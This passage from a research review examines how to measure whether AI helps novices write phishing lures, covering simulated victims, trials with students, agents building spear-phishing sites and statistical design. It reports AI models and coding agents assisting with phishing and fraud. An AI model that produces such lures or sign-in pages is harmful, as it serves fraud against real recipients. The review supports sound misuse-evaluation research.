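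Role-play can add some of the distraction that surveys lack, which makes participants more realistic targets than people who can study each message undisturbed. In *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, people sorted emails on one screen while controlling trains on another, under low, moderate or high workload.

Role-play with an invented identity suits lures that depend on a job or an institution better than lures that depend on details of a particular person's life. A participant who plays an accountant called Alex knows only what the researcher has told her about him, so she can't notice that an email is more polite than his manager's usual ones. If the lure's writer has the same fact sheet, every personal detail will match what she has been told.

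### Models that play the target

AI models can play targets in far larger numbers than people can. They can also stand in for people in attacks that ethics rules bar from live experiments, such as a fake romance, without anyone being hurt. *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which AI agents act out personalised attacks over many messages.

Researchers disagree about whether language models can stand in for people. *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025), which simulates phishing attacks that evolve over time, cites one paper on whether models can replace human participants and another arguing that they cannot. The case for using models is strongest when researchers are choosing which attacks to test on people. It is much weaker when they want to estimate how many people would be fooled, because models don't face the financial risks or time pressure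 that people do.

Xu and colleagues' own experiment shows how much the choice of model can matter, though their models were protecting renters rather than simulating victims. They wrote 300 conversations between a person looking for a flat and somebody offering one. Most were scams, but 60 were legitimate. Five models read each conversation as it unfolded and could let it continue, ask for verification, warn the renter or stop the exchange. No model openly endorsed an unsafe step, but the share of scams in which they intervened ranged from 0% to 96.3%, depending on the model.

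If models that play victims differ as much, a researcher could make the same lure look harmless or dangerous by changing the model. AI developers who report such a test in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, should therefore say which model played the victim and repeat the test with several others. They should also include legitimate requests, because they can't learn anything about the lures from a simulated victim that refuses everything.

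Xu and colleagues fixed the fraudster's scripts in advance, so the next message was the same whatever the model did. This made the comparison between models fair, but it meant the fraudster couldn't respond to a victim's doubts. A simulation could use an attacking model that does respond, but that model might learn tactics that work on the victim model and may not work on people.

Simulated targets may also be unreliable for comparing AI-written with human-written lures, because a model playing a victim might respond to differences that people overlook. Francia and colleagues asked participants which messages came from the AI, and they were right 52.0% of the time, no better than guessing. A simple classifier trained on the same messages was right 88.7% of the time on average across the two sources, even after the researchers had standardised the links, removed the emojis and made the messages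 equally long. A model that detects such differences might favour or distrust AI writing for reasons that would never affect a human reader.

In the Instagram study, AI judges agreed with human experts on 97.75% of 1,200 labels, such as whether a phishing email was persuasive. This shows that the models applied the researchers' definitions much as the experts did. But neither the models nor the experts were the targets, so their agreement is not evidence that emails labelled persuasive would get more clicks.

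### From the laboratory to the inbox

The most direct check on these methods is to test the same people both live and in the laboratory. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* combined 60 test emails in participants' real inboxes with a laboratory task. In the laboratory, the researchers told participants that some of 40 emails were phishing and asked them to rate each from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious". They then calculated d′ from the hits and false alarms.

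Sending many emails matters because a single response is a very noisy measure of how susceptible a person is. Suppose half of a group click on 2% of lures, the other half click on 10%, and a laboratory test perfectly identifies who is in which half. The correlation between the test and people's responses to one real lure would be only about 0.17 (1 would be a perfect match). With 60 lures each, it would be about 0.80. A low correlation with one real email therefore doesn't show that a laboratory test is useless. Sending 60 lures carries a different risk, because people may learn from the first few.

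Even a strong correlation between people's results in the laboratory and at work would not show that the laboratory ranks lures correctly. For example, careful employees might click on 2% of all lures at work and careless ones on 10%, whoever wrote them. In the laboratory, both groups might notice the spelling mistakes in human-written lures, so the careful employees would miss 10% of human-written lures and 30% of AI-written ones, while the careless employees would miss 40% and 60%. The results would correctly distinguish careful employees from careless ones, but they would also show a large advantage for AI that doesn't exist in the inbox.

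A researcher comparing writers needs a correlation across lures, which shows whether the emails that fool more people in the laboratory also get more clicks in the field. *Engineered Persuasion* cites the Phishing Email Suspicion Test, the longer task from which the ageing study took its 40 emails, as a task that has been compared with field results this way. The test's developers still treat suspicion ratings and field outcomes as separate measures.

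Researchers could make the same comparison for AI-written lures without deceiving anyone again, because several organisations already have click rates for emails they have sent. Volunteers could first rate the ten lures from UC San Diego Health, whose click rates ranged from 1.8% for the Outlook password email to 30.8% for the holiday policy email. If the ratings didn't distinguish those two, they would be unlikely to detect the smaller differences between writers. Volunteers could then rate the emails that GPT-4 and a professional wrote from the same briefs for Bethany and colleagues, which would be a harder and more relevant test. Those emails covered only three topics, so researchers would need more such pairs before they could rely on ratings instead of clicks.

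## Measuring what AI adds for novices

Most experiments on AI phishing, including those by Heiding et al., Czybik et al. and Bethany et al., compare messages written by a model with messages written by experts or taken from old scams. They give novices no task, so they can't measure uplift, which requires comparing similar people with and without AI.

Researchers can learn little about how much an AI helps novices by comparing it with experts, because that comparison leaves out how well novices do alone. Suppose 20% of recipients click on a lure, whether an expert or an AI wrote it. A novice who sends whatever the AI writes gains 16 percentage points if novices working alone get 4%, but only 2 if they get 18%.

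Security companies mostly make this comparison too. Hoxhunt, which sells phishing training, has tested AI-written spear phishing against its own expert attackers since 2023. According to SecurityWeek, the AI was 31% less effective than the experts at first and 24% more effective by March 2025. SecurityWeek calls this a 55% improvement, but a rise from 0.69 to 1.24 times the experts' click rate is about 80%. Both figures compare the AI with skilled attackers, who probably need its help least.

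Some researchers test AI models using imagined novices instead of recruiting real ones. For *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, the British government's AI Security Institute tested 14 models on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. It ran more than 20,000 evaluations for three types of imagined offender, including people without technical skills. In 88.5% of cases, the answer scored low on how directly a criminal could use it. Only 5% to 7% of answers looked ready to use or showed specialised insight, and nearly all of those came from open models with weakened or missing safeguards. Mai (2026), who presents the work in full, explains that reports of real incidents rarely identify the AI model involved, so researchers can't simply learn from past crimes how useful each model is to criminals. The scores don't show whether a novice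 would have asked for an answer, recognised it as good or managed to use it.

In *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, Malloy and Tegawende (2026) had AI coding agents copy a website for an imagined user who can't program. Of the 37 agents in their results table, nine produced a working site every time and 16 never did. When an agent wrote its code into the chat instead of into files, the researchers added an instruction to correct it, though a real beginner might not have known what was wrong.

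### The trial with 30 students

*Jailbreaking Generative AI* (Mishra and Varshney, 2025) reports what appears to be the only published trial that randomly assigned phishing novices to work with or without AI. The 30 participants were first-year students from outside computing and electrical engineering, with no experience of phishing or web programming. After a short introduction to phishing and its ethical limits, each student had to write a phishing-style email and build a web page with username and password fields.

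Researchers randomly assigned 15 students to use the internet without generative AI and the other 15 to use only AI systems such as ChatGPT. Everyone worked in a supervised laboratory, and nobody sent an email or collected a real password. The students fitted their sessions around classes over five days, and the lead researcher recorded their working time.

| | Internet only | AI only |
|---|---|---|
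| Completed the work | 3 of 15 (20%) | 15 of 15 (100%) |
| Average working time | about 7 hours | about 3 hours |

If AI made no difference, a gap in completion this large would arise in about one in 100,000 trials. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 48 to 93 percentage points. For new claims about AI's effects, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a test with a 0.5% risk of a false alarm instead of the usual 5%, and this result easily passes it.

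It is less clear what the AI helped with, because Mishra and Varshney give one completion figure for the email and the web page together. Most undergraduates can write an email, but few people who have never programmed can quickly build a working web page, so the 12 students who failed probably got stuck on the page. If so, the trial shows AI making up for missing web skills, which a criminal who buys a ready-made page doesn't need, and reveals little about whether AI makes novices better at deceiving people.

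The times are hard to interpret because most of the internet group never finished. That group's seven-hour average is mainly the time students spent before stopping, while the AI group's three-hour average is the time students took to succeed. Mishra and Varshney calculate a 57% reduction from these averages, but the real saving could be much larger. They don't give separate times for the three students who finished without AI.

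They also report that AI raised productivity from 0.43 to 5.0 tasks per hour. Those figures divide the whole group's completions by the average hours per student. A student with AI completed the work once in three hours, or 0.33 times per hour. The ratio between the groups, about 11.6, is still correct, but it only combines the completion and time results.

The comparison was between AI and the internet, although ordinary users have both. This hardly matters for the completion rate, because everyone with AI finished and adding internet access could not have raised it. Internet access might have changed how long they took.

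The choice of students probably matters more. All of them had recently qualified through the extremely competitive entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology, so they may learn faster than most novices. Less able people might use the AI less well, or might struggle even more without it. The students also knew which group they were in, so some of those without AI may have given up sooner.

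The lead researcher watched all the participants work and knew who had AI, and Mishra and Varshney don't describe any independent marking. This is a small problem when checking whether a page works, but it would be a large one if somebody had to judge how convincing the email was.

### Larger trials of novices in other fields

No newer trial with phishing novices seems to have appeared by December 2026, but governments and AI developers have supported trials on other dangers. The closest to phishing is a hacking study that UK AISI commissioned from RAND, an American research institute. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had 157 participants attempt three chains of simulated attacks and gave AI to a random half of the participants.

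On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Most estimates of AI's effect on completing a whole chain were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder chains with or without AI. AI helped novices most with the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people basic skills and the motivation to continue.

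These results were out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs itself, with models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. A trial of chatbots can therefore badly underestimate what a novice could do by the time the results appear.

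Phishing researchers face the same problem but could repeat a trial with less work. The lures that novices wrote without AI remain usable, so a team could recruit new novices only to write lures with a newer AI system, then send both sets to new recipients. The two groups of novices would no longer come from one random draw, so the team would have to recruit them in the same way and hope that they were alike.

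Biology has the most trials, some of them run by AI developers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 OpenAI trial with 50 experts and 50 students, which found at most a mild benefit that could have been due to chance. A 2025 Anthropic laboratory study with only eight participants found no evidence of uplift.

Two more recent biology trials show how much the choice of outcome can matter. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on computer-based problems, and AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), novices carried out five tasks in a real laboratory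 over 39 four-hour sessions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* describes the benefit in that trial as modest and confined to intermediate steps. The trials differed in other ways too, but they give some reason to doubt that better answers always lead to completed tasks. Similarly, an AI that helps a novice write a more highly rated phishing lure may not get him many more victims.

The laboratory trial is also a good model for choosing a comparison group, because it compared participants who had AI and the internet with participants who had the internet alone. The team registered its protocol before participants started, and its analysis plan before anyone on the team learned which group each participant had been in.

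Small trials can still be useful. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that small trials should describe how AI changes what people do, and should not be judged mainly on statistical significance. But they are poor at finding rare successes. If one novice in 100 succeeds because of AI, a trial with 15 AI users has a 14% chance of including at least one such person, and a trial with 100 has a 63% chance.

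### A trial in two stages

Given the legal and ethical restrictions, researchers could split a phishing trial into two stages. Novices would write lures in a laboratory, and researchers would then send screened lures to people they have permission to test, such as those in an employer's phishing programme or a group of volunteers.

Rajivan and Gonzalez (2018), in *Creative Persuasion*, used a similar design without AI. They paid 105 online workers to write eight phishing emails each. Another 340 people then handled a fictional office manager's inbox, which held ten of these emails, each by a different author, and ten harmless ones. Five people judged each eligible email on a scale from deleting it and blocking the sender to responding immediately. The researchers averaged the scores for each author.

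Rajivan and Gonzalez gave each participant writing phishing emails one of ten real examples to start from, chosen at random, and this example affected how persuasive the participant's own emails were. A trial of AI should therefore give all novices the same starting material. How much the writers edited had no clear relationship with their success, so effort is a poor substitute for measuring results. Rajivan and Gonzalez did not record whether the writers had any security expertise, so their results don't describe novices specifically.

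With AI added and real inboxes in place of the role-play, the trial would run as follows.

1. A random draw gives half the novices AI and the internet, and the other half the internet alone.
2. All of them get the same brief, the same time and the same facts about the recipients, so that nobody has to search for personal data.
3. Reviewers who don't know which authors had AI check every lure against rules that the team wrote beforehand.
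4. The team sends each recipient one lure, chosen at random, from its own mail server and with a link to its own harmless page.
5. The team calculates a click rate for each author, as a share of messages sent, and compares the two groups of authors.

An ethics board would have to consider the novices as well as the recipients, because the trial gives inexperienced people practice in fraud. Mishra and Varshney supervised all their students in person. A larger trial could also keep the lures and session records in the laboratory.

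### What the two stages leave out

Screening can change the result because reviewers may remove more lures from one group than from the other. Suppose novices with and without AI each write 100 lures, and reviewers reject lures that are unreadable or lack a link. They reject 40 from the group without AI and 5 from the group with it. If 10% of recipients click on the remaining lures in both groups, AI seems to make no difference. But the rejected lures would have got no clicks, so the rates for all 100 lures are 6% without AI and 9.5% with it.

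Removing lures that are too cruel can bias the result the other way. An AI system may refuse to write a lure about a sick child, while a novice without AI may write one himself. If such lures work well, the reviewers will remove some of the most effective ones from the group without AI, and the trial will overstate what AI adds.

The team should therefore publish how many lures were rejected in each group and why. It can count unusable lures as failures. For lures too harmful to send, it can calculate the result twice, first assuming they would have got no clicks, then assuming they would have matched the best lure in the trial. If the AI group does better both times, screening can't explain the result.

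The organisers also supply the sender and the website, which keeps recipients safe but removes work that a real novice would have to do. Suppose that, when the team provides the page, 10% of recipients click on lures that novices write without AI and 12% click on those written with it, an advantage of a factor of 1.2. If the novices had to build their own pages, and succeeded as often as Mishra and Varshney's students, only 20% of those without AI would have anything to send. Their click rate would fall to about 2%, and the advantage would be a factor of six. This assumes that people who can build a page write average lures, and that nobody buys a page.

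Novices in these experiments don't have to get an email past a spam filter either. The hacking trial suggests that AI may help beginners most by getting them started. A research team that provides a working mail server, a web page and a list of recipients may therefore remove the obstacles that would have stopped novices without AI.

The trial ends when somebody clicks, so it doesn't measure what a novice would do if a recipient replied. Wired's *AI scammers are better at building trust than humans* (2026) describes research based partly on interviews with 145 former scam workers, some of whom had been trafficked into scam compounds and forced to work there. In the fraud they described, the scammer follows the opening message with a long conversation to build trust, and introduces the fake investment only at the end.

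### Why thousands of recipients may not be enough

Suppose researchers randomly assign 30 novices, 15 to write with AI and 15 without. Each novice writes one lure, which the researchers send to 100 people. The trial has 3,000 recipients but only 30 randomly assigned writers. If the AI group happens to include a gifted writer, her talent will affect the results from all 100 of her recipients, and sending her lure to another 100 people won't correct that imbalance.

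The author is therefore the unit of randomisation. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, warn that treating grouped responses as independent invalidates both the sample size calculation and the conclusions. Statisticians allow for the grouping with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of recipients per author, and ρ (rho), the intraclass correlation, measures how similar the responses to one author's lures are. It is 0 if responses to the same author are no more alike than responses to different authors, and 1 if everyone who gets a particular author's lures responds the same way. Dividing the number of recipients by the design effect gives the number of independent recipients who would provide the same information.

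With 100 recipients per author and a ρ of 0.05:

design effect = 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.05 = 5.95

3,000 ÷ 5.95 ≈ 504

The trial's 3,000 recipients therefore provide about as much information as 504 independent recipients would. If the true click rates were 5% without AI and 10% with it, the trial would have a 57% chance of detecting the difference by the usual standard. A researcher who wrongly treated all 3,000 as independent would expect to detect it almost every time.

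Recruiting more authors helps much more than adding recipients, as the table shows for the same ρ.

| Authors | Recipients per author | Total recipients | Equivalent independent recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 504 |
| 60 | 50 | 3,000 | 870 |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 2,069 |

With 30 authors, the equivalent number cannot exceed 600 (30 ÷ 0.05), however many emails the team sends. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% requires about 864, so 30 authors are too few. With 100 recipients per author, the trial would need about 52 authors, or 88 under the stricter standard for new claims about AI.

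The value of 0.05 is only an assumption. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most intraclass correlations in practice lie between 0 and 0.20. At 0.20, the 3,000 recipients would be equivalent to only 144 independent ones. The correlation for phishing may well be above 0.05, because the topic of an email has such a large effect. The click rates for six lures at UC San Diego Health imply a ρ of about 0.10 if each lure had come from a different author. At that value, the 3,000 recipients would be equivalent to 275.

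Researchers can lower ρ by asking each novice for several lures on assigned topics and dividing that novice's recipients among the lures, so that one lucky choice of subject matters less. They should also publish the ρ they find, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends, so that later teams don't have to guess it.

### The claim each outcome can support

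The same guidelines suggest stating a result in one sentence that names the people, the AI access, the comparison, the outcome and the period. For the student trial, that sentence would be, "Over five days, giving first-year students AI instead of the internet raised the share who completed a phishing-style email and sign-in page by 80 percentage points."

| Outcome | Claim that a well-run trial can support |
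|---|---|
| Completion | AI enables more novices of this kind to produce the required material in the time allowed. |
| Time | AI helps novices produce it sooner, if the analysis accounts for those who never finish. |
| Rated quality | Judges who don't know which authors had AI find the lures more convincing. |
| Clicks | More of these recipients follow the link when novices write with AI and the researchers provide the sender, page and delivery. |

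Completion is the most useful of these outcomes when a task has a clear end, such as a working web page, and novices often fail at it. It is nearly useless for the email alone, since almost anybody can write one. Time matters mainly because it affects how many attacks a novice can attempt. But a faster novice may just stop earlier, so researchers who care about volume should also count the usable lures each person produces in a fixed period.

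Ratings cost little and can include lures that reviewers would not allow anyone to send, but they measure only judges' opinions unless researchers have shown that higher-rated lures also get more clicks. Clicks are the only one of the four outcomes that depends on how recipients behave. A two-stage trial with enough authors that measured clicks would provide the first direct evidence on whether AI makes novices' lures more effective.
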